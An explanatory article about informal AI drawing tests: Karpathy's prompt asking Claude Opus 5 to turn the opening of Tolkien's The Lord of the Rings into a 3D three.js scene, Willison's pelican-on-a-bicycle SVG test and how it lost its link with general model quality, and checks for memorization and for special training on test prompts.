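# Karpathy's Middle-earth test: asking Claude Opus 5 to turn a paragraph of Tolkien into a 3D scene

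## What Karpathy asked for and what Claude Opus 5 made

The Middle-earth test is an informal test of AI models in which a person gives a model a short literary text and a fixed amount of computing, and the model writes a program that shows the text as an animated 3D scene in a web browser. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI and now works at its competitor Anthropic, proposed the idea on the social network X at the start of August 2026. He had given the opening of J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released eight days before. The model worked for about two hours and wrote about 5,500 lines of code.

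Claude Opus 5 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast amount of text to generate text, including computer code. Code can draw pictures, so people have long used drawing tasks to get a quick feel for a new model. The best known is the pelican test, which the programmer Simon Willison has run on new models since October 2024. It asks for a pelican riding a bicycle, drawn as an SVG, a text format that describes a flat picture as shapes with coordinates. Karpathy opened his post by saying that LLMs are starting to outgrow tests of this sort, and he offered the Tolkien scene as "one idea to generalize it". 宝玉 (2026) included this opening in a quote-post, *AJ 这 3D 渲染测试确实比鹈鹕骑自行车靠谱多了👍*, and judged the 3D task far more dependable than the pelican test.

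### The request and its figures

Karpathy said he gave the model the first paragraph of the book and a budget of one million tokens, and asked it to render the text in three.js. Three.js is a JavaScript library for drawing 3D graphics in a browser. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language *Незграбно, але цікаво* (2026) mistranslates the library's name as "three JavaScript versions" of the text. A token is the unit of text or image data that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies charge by the token. A token budget caps how many the model may use.

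Karpathy valued his budget at about $10, which is a maximum, not the amount spent. The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth* reports that the whole thing cost roughly ten dollars, but that would be true only if the model used its entire budget, and Karpathy didn't say how many tokens it used.

Karpathy's token allowance was tiny by the standards of that week. 新智元's *Opus 5一夜手搓3A级游戏，狂烧6.9亿Token* (2026) describes his run as part of a wave of browser games made with Opus 5, which began when the investor Matt Shumer posted a video of a first-person shooter built entirely from generated code. One 3D game it covers used 690 million tokens and cost $423, and a cycling race used 1.2 billion tokens and cost $863. Karpathy's scene had to fit into less than a six-hundredth of the smaller total, so it is not surprising that it looks rougher than the games circulating at the same time.

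The 5,500 lines are procedural, meaning that the code computes every shape and movement without ready-made models or video files. Benzinga's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Has Moved Beyond Simple Prompts* (2026) quotes Karpathy's account of how the model gave each of its "various polygon assets" (objects with surfaces made of flat facets) a position in space, as three coordinates, and then wrote the code that animates them. In InternetUA's rendering of the same passage, Karpathy found it a little impressive that the result did anything at all. He called the scene as a whole "kind of janky but fun", where janky means clumsy and badly fitted together.

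Karpathy also liked the example because he thought nobody would build something this specific by hand. He argued that it would take far too much work for the result, whereas LLMs "have all the stamina and patience in the world". He went on to imagine game worlds made on demand for a single player.

Karpathy posted at 03:00 Universal Time on Sunday 2 August, which was eight o'clock on Saturday evening in California. That time comes from the post's identification number, which is in the link InternetUA gives, because X builds the time of posting into each number. The time difference explains why Benzinga dates the post to Saturday, while the copy that 宝玉 quoted appeared in a post stamped early on 2 August.

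Anyone repeating the test would have to do so without Karpathy's exact prompt or the name of his harness. He paraphrased the prompt, and people who looked for the original to try on other models did not find it. A harness is the software around a model that lets it run code, open a browser, take screenshots and carry on over many steps. A two-hour job like this needs one because an LLM on its own only emits text. Karpathy's must at least have drawn the scene and sent still images of it back to the model, since he described the model checking its work that way.

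This makes Karpathy's task harder to use as a possible successor to Willison's pelican test, whose prompt is a single sentence that anyone can paste into any model. Someone who wants to try Karpathy's task on a rival model has to make up the wording and choose the harness, and either choice could be the reason the rival's scene comes out better or worse.

The missing details also help show what kind of test this is. A benchmark has fixed tasks and a stated scoring rule, so other people can repeat it and compare scores. In a vibe check, people look at what a model produced and form an impression, without a scoring rule. The Decoder classes Karpathy's scene, along with that summer's browser games, as vibe checks. Its summary attributes this view to Karpathy, but in the body of the article the view reads as the outlet's own. The label fits in either case, because Karpathy didn't score the result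 and "janky but fun" is an impression.

### What the scene shows

The finished piece is titled "A Long-Expected Party", after the first chapter of the book. It runs in a browser, and Karpathy posted the source code so that others could play the scene back and change it. It is more like a short animated film than a world to walk around in, although several outlets called it a 3D world.

It is about Bilbo Baggins, a rich, elderly hobbit (one of the small, home-loving people of Tolkien's Middle-earth) who lives at Bag End, a house dug into a hill. The scene shows his birthday party and a tunnel heaped with treasure. Bilbo vanishes and comes back, and a ring appears at the end.

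The scene has obvious faults. The house sits under a dome of turf, and its windows hang in the air some distance from it. Small cubes flutter about; one viewer took them for bees or butterflies and liked them best of all. The loose windows are a typical error for this way of working, because three.js treats a window and a wall as separate objects, each with its own position, and does not check that they touch. A person would notice the gap at a glance, but the model had only a series of screenshots to go by, and Karpathy blamed this for the remaining rough spots.

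Some viewers objected more to the treatment of Bilbo's disappearance than to the windows. In the book's opening pages, the neighbours remember the "disappearance" from sixty years before, when Bilbo left home without warning on a long journey and later returned with a fortune. In the scene, he vanishes as if by magic and reappears the same way. One viewer defended this as a joke in keeping with the source, because the prose is dry and comic, the neighbours were baffled, and a reader with only that passage can't know how Bilbo left.

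The ring undermines that defence. The opening passage doesn't mention one, so the model was evidently drawing on more of the story, and a reader who knows about the ring could be expected to know about the journey too. A kinder explanation is that the model may have confused this disappearance with one later in the same chapter, when Bilbo slips on the ring and vanishes in front of his party guests. That would still be a mistake about the passage, but it wouldn't mean the model had failed to understand the word.

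The Decoder reports that Opus 5 placed and animated the objects, but the audio came from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech and other generated sound. Sound adds a good deal to a scene like this, so it is easier to judge the model's work with the sound off.

### Which paragraph was it?

Karpathy wrote that he used the first paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings*, and news reports repeated this. The scene does not match that paragraph very well.

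The first paragraph of the chapter is one sentence long. In it Bilbo announces a magnificent party for his hundred-and-eleventh birthday, and the village of Hobbiton talks of little else. There is no treasure in it, and nobody disappears. Both come from the second paragraph, which recalls Bilbo's disappearance and unexpected return and then passes on the local belief that the hill at Bag End is full of tunnels stuffed with treasure. (The book also has a prologue, whose first paragraph introduces hobbits in general, but the scene's title and its party rule that out.)

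Either Karpathy pasted in more than he said, using "first paragraph" loosely for the opening passage, or he pasted in a single sentence and the model supplied the rest from what it had learned of the book in training. The treasure tunnel supports the first explanation. It is village gossip that someone retelling the plot from memory would probably leave out, yet the scene places it prominently beside the other main item from the same paragraph. But a model that has nearly memorized the opening of a famous novel could continue to the second paragraph unaided, and at least one element, the ring, did come from outside both paragraphs. We would need the original prompt to tell which explanation is right.

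How much text the model received affects what the run shows. If the model was given both paragraphs, nearly everything on the screen is an interpretation of that text, and the ring is an embellishment. If it was given only the sentence about the party, most of the scene is recall, and a test meant to show how a model turns words into space largely measured how well it remembers Tolkien. Until someone produces the prompt, the input can't be described more exactly than "the opening of the first chapter".

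### The model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. That night, Willison (2026) quoted the company's description of a "thoughtful and proactive model" that comes close to Claude Fable 5 at half the price. Opus 5 cost the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and ranked first on the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Fable 5. Karpathy had therefore picked one of the strongest models then available to the public, and a fairly cheap one for its strength.

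Anthropic's announcement describes a benchmark task in which Opus 5 received a drawing of a machine part and had to write code to rebuild the part as a solid object in FreeCAD, an engineering design program. The model was deliberately given no way to view the drawing, so it wrote its own image-analysis software, extracted the geometry from the raw pixels and reconstructed the whole part. Anthropic chose this example, and a machine part, unlike a hobbit's birthday party, has a correct shape to recover. Still, the result suggests that the floating windows in the Tolkien scene come less from a general inability to handle coordinates than from the difficulty of inventing a large scene with nothing to measure it against. On the other hand, when Willison first got a pelican on a bicycle from the same model, the bicycle had no wheels.

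Opus 5 is no longer the leading model. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, was in use by October, and Willison (2026), in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, credited it with meaningful improvements in several skills that a game needs, including 3D modelling. "Vibe" in that title comes from "vibe coding", a phrase Willison credits to Karpathy, which means making software by telling a model what one wants while paying little attention to the code. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Tom's Hardware's *Fable 5.2 creates an underwater world in a browser* describes a scene that this model made from a 40-line prompt. The scene takes up only 96 kilobytes and runs at 180 frames a second. The task closely resembles Karpathy's, though a 40-line prompt gives a model far more direction than a paragraph of Tolkien. The faults in Opus 5's August scene therefore don't show the limit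 of what such models can do as of December.

### Karpathy's position

Karpathy co-founded OpenAI, then ran AI at the carmaker Tesla and later started an education company, Eureka Labs. Since May 2026, according to The Decoder, he has worked at Anthropic on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Claude Opus 5, the model in his post, was Anthropic's newest.

Some readers objected to that. They thought a researcher trusted for his independence was now advertising for Anthropic, and they said his position had changed. In an earlier interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked Karpathy why he expected "the decade of agents and not the year of agents", agents being models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Less than a year later, Karpathy was praising a model for two hours of unattended work.

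His defenders answered that the models had improved in the meantime and he had noticed. They also said the post makes a poor advertisement, since it calls the result janky and ends by saying that the model cannot properly watch video or play a game, so it had to judge its animation from screenshots and went wrong several times. According to InternetUA, Karpathy said these capabilities are still quite lacking.

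The charge that Karpathy changed his position is weak, because someone can believe that dependable agents are ten years away and still enjoy a wobbly animation from an undependable one. However, the second answer does not resolve the concern about his conflict of interest. Karpathy presented the weakness as one that LLMs in general share, so admitting it does not put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its competitors. As an Anthropic employee, he also had reasons to try Claude first.

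The source is public, so anyone can count the lines of code, run the scene and see the windows. The two hours and the size of the budget come from Karpathy alone, though there is no particular reason to doubt him. His position could have had more influence on what he chose to show. He posted one scene from one model, didn't say whether he had discarded earlier attempts, and didn't include a rival model's version for comparison.

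## Why the pelican test stopped ranking models

A drawing test stops being useful when people can no longer learn anything about the models from its results. That happened quickly with the unicorn that OpenAI's GPT-4 drew in 2022, because the test only showed whether a model that had read nothing but text could draw at all. With the pelican test, people assumed that models could draw and compared their drawings. It lasted longer, and its decline is harder to date.

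### GPT-4's unicorn

Sébastien Bubeck, a machine learning theorist at Microsoft Research, had access to GPT-4 months before its release in March 2023. One night he asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing figures in mathematical documents. In the This American Life episode *Greetings, People Of Earth*, David Kestenbaum describes the drawing as having an oval body, four rectangles for legs with little squares for hooves, a mane, an oval head and a tiny yellow triangle for the horn.

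The picture was crude, but the version of GPT-4 that Bubeck tried had never seen an image, so anything it knew about where a horn goes came from text and code. Bubeck was also confident that it had nothing to copy, since hardly anyone would draw a unicorn in a mathematical typesetting language. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), he concluded that the model "really understands what is a unicorn". He and his colleagues published their experiments that spring in a paper, crediting GPT-4 in the title with "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, meaning intelligence as broad as a person's.

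His colleague Ece Kamar suspected at first that the model had memorized a pink unicorn. So the researchers edited the code to remove the horn and turn the animal around, gave the edited code to a fresh session of GPT-4 and asked for the horn back. The model put it on the head. This is better evidence than the drawing, because a memorized file would be little help with a hornless unicorn facing the other way, and the model had to find the head in the code and work out where its top was.

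Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Wired in 2023 that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims" (*Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*). The unicorn is an example of both, because finding its head is interesting but still a long way from general intelligence.

Bubeck had turned to odd requests like this because he no longer trusted ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4 passed most of them easily, and the answers might have been in its training data. GPT-4 could reproduce the identifying code that Google had put in BIG-bench, its large collection of test tasks, to reveal whether a model had trained on them.

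The unicorn test solved that problem only once. After one text-trained model had drawn a recognizable animal, a second success was no surprise, and the paper had also made TikZ unicorns famous.

### What the pelican prompt asks of a model

Willison wanted to compare models, so he needed a prompt that was easy to run on all of them. His full prompt was "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". When he introduced it in *Pelicans on a bicycle* (Willison, 2024) on 25 October 2024, he had already run it on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He said he chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such SVG files were available for models to have trained on.

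The subject is also difficult to draw. In his May 2026 conference talk *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) explained that pelicans are hard to draw, bicycles are hard to draw, and pelicans can't ride bicycles. The last point matters because a model has to decide how a bird with short legs reaches the pedals, and can't just put a standard pelican next to a standard bicycle.

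Willison pointed out in an earlier talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, that the comments models leave in SVG code can show how they divided the drawing into parts. A prompt in *VectorGym* (2026), a benchmark for SVG code, lists the stages of such a drawing: planning the canvas, breaking the subject into simple shapes, calculating their coordinates, choosing colours and assembling the drawing.

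The coordinates cause most of the trouble. Suppose a model centres the wheels at (200, 400) and (440, 400). The frame's tubes have to end at those two points, the pedals have to turn about a third point between them, and each leg has to start inside the bird's body and finish on a pedal. If the model moves the bird 30 units left, the top of each leg has to move with it while the foot stays where it is.

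The order of the shapes also matters, because an SVG viewer paints them in the order the file lists them and later shapes cover earlier ones. To seat the pelican properly, the model has to write the far leg, then the frame, then the near leg. If it writes both legs after the frame, they appear on the same side of the bicycle, which is still one of the most common faults.

Willison usually sends the prompt with no tools, so the model draws without seeing the picture. It can check its numbers only by reasoning before it answers.

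### From crude shapes to finished illustrations

The first pelicans were poor. In one from October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle and the bird as a grey oval, with a beak that Willison compared to a yellow banana smile. A year later, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) still thought even the best models' attempts looked laughable.

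The pelican drawings improved a lot over the following winter. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drew a pelican with a fish in its bicycle basket, and Willison thought the model's pelican illustrations were good enough to use. By autumn, models routinely drew competent pelicans. The best drawings from GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November, show a sound bicycle frame with one of the pelican's legs on each side. Gemini 4 Carbon adds a sailor hat and a beach.

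Small models can still fail completely. In May, Willison tried 21 compressed versions of a small IBM model, Granite 4.1 3B, hoping to see quality fall as the files shrank. He reports in *205 posts tagged “llm-release”* that they were all terrible, with no pattern relating quality to size. A test can therefore fail to rank models because it is too hard as well as too easy.

### How the link with general quality broke

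The pelican test began as a joke about how absurdly difficult it is to compare LLMs. For about a year, though, models that drew better pelicans also tended to be better at other things. In July 2026, when the test was 21 months old, Willison wrote in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026) that this connection was now "mostly severed". His example was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It drew a much better pelican than Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but Willison, who likes GLM, did not think it was in Fable's class as a model.

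Willison had seen the same thing in April. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (2026), he compared Alibaba's Qwen model, a 21-gigabyte file running on his laptop, with Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. He preferred Qwen's pelican. Opus got the bicycle frame wrong, and got it wrong in a different way when he raised its thinking level to the maximum. To rule out special training on pelicans, he asked both models for a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's. He still very much doubted that Qwen was the more useful model.

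An earlier case comes from his account of November 2025. He thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican of that month's leading models, but he says most practitioners would agree that Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model for the next couple of months. This was just over a year after the test began, which fits his estimate that the correlation lasted about a year.

The timing suggests a reason, since November 2025 was also when, in Willison's view, coding agents became dependable enough for daily work. OpenAI and Anthropic had spent much of that year training models on code whose correctness a computer could check, especially for use inside harnesses. People began to judge models by how well they handled long jobs with many tool calls. Willison says the pelican test's biggest limitation is that it doesn't measure how reliably a model uses tools as a conversation grows.

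Models' drawing skill may also have improved separately from their other abilities. In October 2026, Willison wrote in *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”* that Google was the only lab he knew of whose staff had worked specifically on SVG. Such work can improve a model's pelicans without improving the model overall. Training on the pelican prompt itself is a separate matter, and an experiment that Willison (2026) quoted in July found no sign of it.

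This evidence rests on one person's judgement of drawings and on models' general reputations. Willison didn't calculate a correlation, and it would be hard to say exactly how strong the link between drawing quality and reputation was, even in the year it held up well. But a small model running on a laptop beat a leading one, and that mismatch is large enough that the conclusion doesn't depend on fine judgement. Willison himself advised in July, "don't go using pelicans to compare models!"

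Pelican drawings still tend to reflect large differences in ability between related models. Mistral Large 3, released by the French company Mistral in December 2025, drew a terrible pelican and scored 9 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Its successor drew a good one and scored 38. Within Google's Gemini 4 family, Willison ranked Carbon's pelicans above Neon's and Neon's above Hydrogen's. Carbon scored 60 on the index, Neon 61 and Hydrogen 54, so his ranking matched the index in placing Hydrogen last but reversed Carbon and Neon, which were practically level.

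### What Willison still gets from it

Willison kept running the pelican test after July, partly because it makes him use a new model before he writes about it. It is a "hello world" exercise, the programmer's term for a trivial first program that shows a system is working. The test also gives him something to share, and readers of the forum Hacker News complain if a new model arrives without its pelican.

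Running the test can be more informative than the picture it produces. When he tried Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it used 13,241 tokens for reasoning and only 3,417 for the answer, so one pelican cost 25 cents. Moonshot also counted his nine-word prompt as 95 tokens, while OpenAI's system counts it as 10. It counted "hi" as 86 tokens, so he inferred that Moonshot was adding about 85 tokens of hidden instructions to every request.

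The pelican test still shows whether models small enough to run on a laptop can write valid SVG and handle basic geometry. One model failed by responding that someone had generated a pelican SVG in 1860, with the bird perched on the saddle. Its makers had trained the base model on English text from before 1931, then used modern Claude models to help turn it into a chatbot.

The drawings can also identify a model, because each family tends to have its own style. Willison has used pelicans to guess who made an anonymous preview model. In November 2026 he reported that Claire Vo, who runs an AI product for managers, had found the pelican prompt among the requests of people abusing her free trials, some of whom were reselling her tokens. Willison presumes they wanted to find out which model they were getting.

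He finds comparisons within a model family the most useful, particularly between different effort levels of the same model. The effort level is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

### One model at five effort levels

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which has five such levels. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, Willison (2026) sent the model the same prompt at each level.

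| Effort | Output tokens | Time | Cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,998 | 23.8 s | 10.0 cents | Simple drawing, apparently made without reasoning |
| Medium | 1,977 | 23 s | 9.9 cents | Again no reasoning |
| High | 2,612 | 29.6 s | 13.1 cents | A short plan first, but little difference in the drawing |
| Extra high | 36,767 | 7 min 51 s | $1.83 | Long planning of wings, legs and pedals, with a bird made too large on purpose |
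| Maximum | 65,927 | 13 min 54 s | $3.30 | A leg on each side of the frame, feet on the pedals, wing on the handlebars, blue hat, fish in a basket |

The first three settings produced nearly the same result at nearly the same cost. The token count then rose fourteenfold. The last drawing cost 33 times as much as the first, and Willison called it the best pelican he had seen from any Anthropic model.

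The summary of Fable 5.1's reasoning shows what it used some of the tokens for. It had to work out by arithmetic that the beak, at coordinates (484, 84), would overlap the helmet it was planning, which a human illustrator would see immediately. It then made the helmet smaller and moved the ends of its curve. It also noticed that the front fork leaned backwards and moved a control point to correct it, and it considered adding a handlebar bell but decided against it.

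After these runs, a single pelican per model looks like a shaky basis for comparison. If someone had compared Fable 5.1 at low effort with a rival at maximum, the pictures would have reflected the settings more than the models. Price isn't a reliable guide to pelican quality either, since Willison still saw more flair in the pelicans from Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models.

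Higher effort settings don't always produce better pelicans. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 drew similar ones at low, high and maximum effort. Fable 5.2, the next model in Anthropic's series, returned no picture at maximum effort because it used up 128,000 tokens thinking. It drew its best pelican one level below. Anyone who tested it only at maximum effort would have recorded a failure, even though the model draws very well.

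### Solved, saturated or misleading

After Willison posted the maximum-effort pelican, a commenter on Hacker News called the test "a solved benchmark". People often conflate that claim with two others, that the test no longer ranks models and that it no longer predicts their other abilities. Each of the three claims can be true without the others.

A test is saturated when the leading models perform too similarly for it to rank them. This can happen before the task is solved, while all the models still make mistakes. OtherShrezzing, another Hacker News commenter, described the pelicans of summer 2026 roughly as unmistakably pelicans on bicycles, but "rendered poorly, from every model". If that is right, the test was close to saturated even though the task was nowhere near solved.

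Willison's evidence from April and July shows that the pelican test stopped predicting a model's general quality while it still produced visible differences. GLM-5.2 drew a better pelican than Fable 5, and a viewer can easily rank the two pictures, but that ranking is a wrong guide to the models. If the test had been saturated, the two pelicans would have been equally good. Asking for harder birds on harder vehicles would therefore not necessarily have made the test predictive again.

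People disagree most about whether models have solved the task. Some viewers say they have yet to see a correct pelican on a bicycle, and that putting both legs on the near side is an error regardless of taste. Others reply that models no longer fail in obviously awful ways, and that people are now arguing about which picture they prefer. The nine-word prompt doesn't specify how detailed the bird should be or how much longer its legs can be than a real pelican's.

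The autumn drawings partly support both sides. Kimi K3.1 Pro put both of the pelican's legs on the same side of the frame. GLM-5.4's bicycle has an odd connection at the front and doesn't look as if it would steer. Meta's Muse Wonder left out one bar of the frame, and Mistral Large 4 put both pedals in front of the frame. These are errors rather than matters of taste, because they depart from the shape a bicycle needs to work.

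Complaints about the best models' drawings are smaller. Willison objected to some weird little fingers on the handlebars and a pouch slightly out of line with the beak in Fable 5.2's best pelican. He found nothing wrong with the one GPT-6.2 Astra drew at maximum effort. Given enough tokens, a handful of models can now draw the scene without a structural mistake, and choosing between them is largely a matter of taste. The models just behind them still differ in more than taste, so it is fair to call the test solved only for the best drawings by the best models.

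A professional illustrator would still do better than any of the models. That is a reason to doubt large claims about AI and art, but it matters less for a test meant to compare models with each other.

### What a longer 3D task adds, and what it costs

Karpathy's task tests several things that the pelican prompt doesn't, most importantly whether a model can work for a long time. Fable 5.1 spent under 14 minutes on the pelican even at maximum effort, whereas Opus 5 worked on the Tolkien scene for about two hours. During that time it had to use tools, look at what it had made and keep thousands of lines of code consistent. This is much closer to the ability that Willison said the pelican doesn't test.

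A still picture can also hide mistakes that appear only when something moves. In April, GLM-5.1 animated its pelican without being asked. The picture looked excellent as a still, but the animation overrode the instruction that placed the bird on the page, so the pelican bobbed in a corner, far from its bicycle, while the wheels turned. When Willison told the model about the problem, it explained the cause and fixed it.

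A 3D scene also requires more accurate geometry. In a flat picture, a foot drawn over a pedal looks attached to it because there is only one point of view. In a 3D scene, the foot and the pedal must also be at the same depth, or a moving camera will show the gap between them. The windows floating beside Bilbo's house are this kind of error, and might have gone unnoticed in a flat drawing of the house from the front.

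Some of this can be done without Tolkien, because the pelican test's limits come more from asking for a flat picture in a single prompt than from the choice of a pelican. People can also use a harness for the pelican test, and Willison has asked models for 3D pelicans. One that GPT-6 Astra built in Blender, a 3D modelling program, would have cost $4.24 at list prices.

In exchange, the Middle-earth test lacks most of what made the pelican test popular. A low-effort pelican from Fable 5.1 takes 24 seconds, and Karpathy's $10 budget would pay for about a hundred of them. It would pay for only three at maximum effort, so the price difference between the two tests is smaller at that setting. The time needed to judge the results is harder to reduce. Willison can compare four models at three effort levels by looking at a single grid of twelve pelicans, but someone comparing animated scenes has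 to watch each one in turn.

By November Willison had begun using a longer test of his own alongside the pelican. It asks for a three.js animation, built on real map data, in which Yonkers, a city just north of New York, stands up as a giant robot and stomps around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn. He runs it inside coding harnesses. To compare OpenAI's two newest models, he needed a split-screen video. He had one of the models make it, then had to ask for a 20-second version because the first, at 10 seconds, was too short.

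The extra work produced a visible difference. GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper variant Sol failed to turn Yonkers into a convincing robot, while Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon did better. Astra also trailed Fable 5.2 slightly on various benchmarks that month, so the animation results agreed with the wider evidence. The pelican results had also agreed with such evidence for a year before they stopped matching it. Willison published the full prompt, so other people can run the same test on the next models and see whether the agreement lasts.

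## Choosing the text and checking for prior exposure

*The Lord of the Rings* is an awkward choice of text for anyone repeating Karpathy's task, because the web that companies train their models on is full of quotations from the book and of paintings, film stills and commentary about it. This raises the problem of contamination. If a model's training data already included a test's task or its answers, the result can overstate the model's ability.

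### What a test text should offer

The text should name things that a program can draw. It should also leave the model some decisions, because a paragraph that fixes every colour and distance mostly tests whether the model follows instructions. Viewers should be able to tell quickly whether the 3D scene matches the text. Few pictures of what the text describes should already exist, because the model can rely on them instead of the text.

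These aims conflict because people usually recognize a scene at a glance from pictures they have seen, and those pictures are probably in the training data too. Detail also involves a trade-off. If a text mentions a green door with a brass knob, a viewer can check for the door, but the model has little to decide. Tolkien's "party of special magnificence" leaves nearly everything to the model, so a viewer has little basis for calling the result wrong.

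Willison's prompt avoided the problem of existing pictures by asking for something absurd, a pelican riding a bicycle. People can still judge the drawing because they know what pelicans and bicycles look like. A paragraph can work the same way if it puts familiar things into an arrangement that nobody has illustrated.

Viewers recognized Bag End immediately, but illustrators and film-makers have been depicting it for decades. Tolkien's opening also isn't especially concrete, since nearly everything in it that a program could draw comes from the second paragraph.

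Easy recognition is probably the best of these aims to give up. Viewers who don't know the text can read the paragraph in less than a minute before watching the scene, but nobody outside the lab can remove the films' influence from a model that has already trained on them.

### What the model added to Tolkien

Several viewers thought that the Bag End in Karpathy's scene looked like the one in Peter Jackson's films, but the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems that the model drew on the films. The opening places Bag End at a hill full of tunnels, so a model could arrive at a house under turf from the text alone. *The Hobbit*, Tolkien's earlier book, also describes Bilbo's home at length, as a hole in a hill with a round door and round windows. A model that remembered that description could produce a similar house without drawing on the films.

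The ring at the end of the scene is harder to explain without prior exposure to the book, because nobody would guess it from a party and some treasure. Unless Karpathy pasted the chapter heading in with the text, the model also supplied the scene's title from memory.

*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models know particular books. The researchers took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, hid that name, and asked the model to fill it in. The passages give almost no clue to the answer. One of the researchers got none right using only the passages, and always guessing "Mary" scored 0.6%. A model that often succeeds was therefore almost certainly trained on the book or long quotations from it.

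One study asked GPT-4 to name the character in 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. It succeeded on 51% of the passages from *The Fellowship of the Ring*, the first volume of *The Lord of the Rings*, which ranked 17th. *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* ranked first with 98%. These figures are for a 2023 model from another company, so they don't show how much of Tolkien Opus 5 remembers. But Opus 5 is much newer and stronger, so it probably knows one of the most quoted fantasy novels at least as well.

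A model can sometimes recall much more of a book than a name. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities for each token, so a model that gives every correct token a 90% probability has only about a 0.5% chance of producing all 50. The researchers counted anything above 0.1% as extraction, and they repeated the test about every ten characters through each book.

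Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few famous ones, and it reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few words. That result makes it more plausible that Karpathy pasted in only the sentence about the party and the model continued to the treasure from memory. But it doesn't make it likely, because the same experiments show that a given model may not have memorized a book even if the book is famous.

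### Does it matter if the model remembered?

Critics of Karpathy's test argued that it measured recall, because he would have got much the same scene if he had left out the paragraph and just asked for the opening of *The Lord of the Rings*.

Recall doesn't help a model much, because a remembered film contains no list of coordinates and doesn't specify how Bilbo should move from one moment to the next. The scene's faults also suggest that Claude didn't reproduce somebody's finished 3D model of Bag End, because the windows are outside the walls, whereas a finished model would presumably have them in the right place.

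This is a good defence of the scene as a test of writing 3D code, but it doesn't support the claim that the model turned a text into a place, because the place may have come from something other than the text. Memory is also a problem when comparing models. On the passages from *The Fellowship of the Ring*, GPT-4 scored 51% and the model behind ChatGPT at the time scored 20%, although OpenAI made both. If two models differ that much in what they remember, the one with the better Tolkien scene could owe some of its lead to memory.

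Memory can also make a scene worse. Chang and colleagues found that when GPT-4 guessed a name wrongly, the name was about four times as likely to be associated with a book it had memorized well as with one it had barely memorized. Bilbo's magical vanishing in Karpathy's scene may similarly come from the model's memory of a later part of the same chapter.

### Castillo's check for special training

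A model can also have prior exposure because a lab trained it for a test on purpose. People have long suspected this of the pelican test. Willison answered in November 2025 that a cheating lab would get caught, because he would try any model that drew an excellent pelican on other creatures and other vehicles, and notably worse results would give the training away. He also quoted a denial from OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin: "we do not hill climb on svg art". (To hill climb is to keep adjusting a system so that one score goes up.)

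Topfi, a commenter on Hacker News, thought such cases already existed. Grok 4 Fast drew a fairly consistent pelican but a barely recognizable mushroom in a rowboat. The small Qwen model whose pelican had beaten Claude Opus 4.7's did no better with a sloth on a skateboard. These concerns are reasonable, but a sloth on a skateboard may be harder to draw, and any single drawing may be bad by chance.

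Dylan Castillo's *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to get 48 prompts, keeping Willison's wording almost unchanged. The animals were a pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat, and the vehicles were a bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat. He got 1,008 drawings by sending each prompt three times to each of seven models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max.

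Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each drawing from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and how coherent the action was, and Castillo averaged the three ratings. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

This low rank doesn't clear the labs by itself. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of the bicycle drawings, so bicycles are hard, and a lab could train on them and still get worse results than it gets with skateboards. Castillo therefore fitted a regression, a statistical method that here splits each score into parts:

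score = the lab's general level + the difficulty of that animal on that vehicle + the lab's extra on pelicans + the lab's extra on bicycles + the lab's extra on the exact pair + chance

If a lab had trained on the famous prompt, one or more of its extras should be clearly above zero. The pelican extras ran from −0.11 to +0.14 points, all well within chance. The bicycle extras ran from −0.18 for Grok to +0.27 for Gemini. GLM-5.2 had the largest extra on the exact pair, +0.35, but a gap that big would occur by chance about one time in eight. Only Gemini's bicycle figure passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, and with 21 such figures, about one would be expected to pass by chance.

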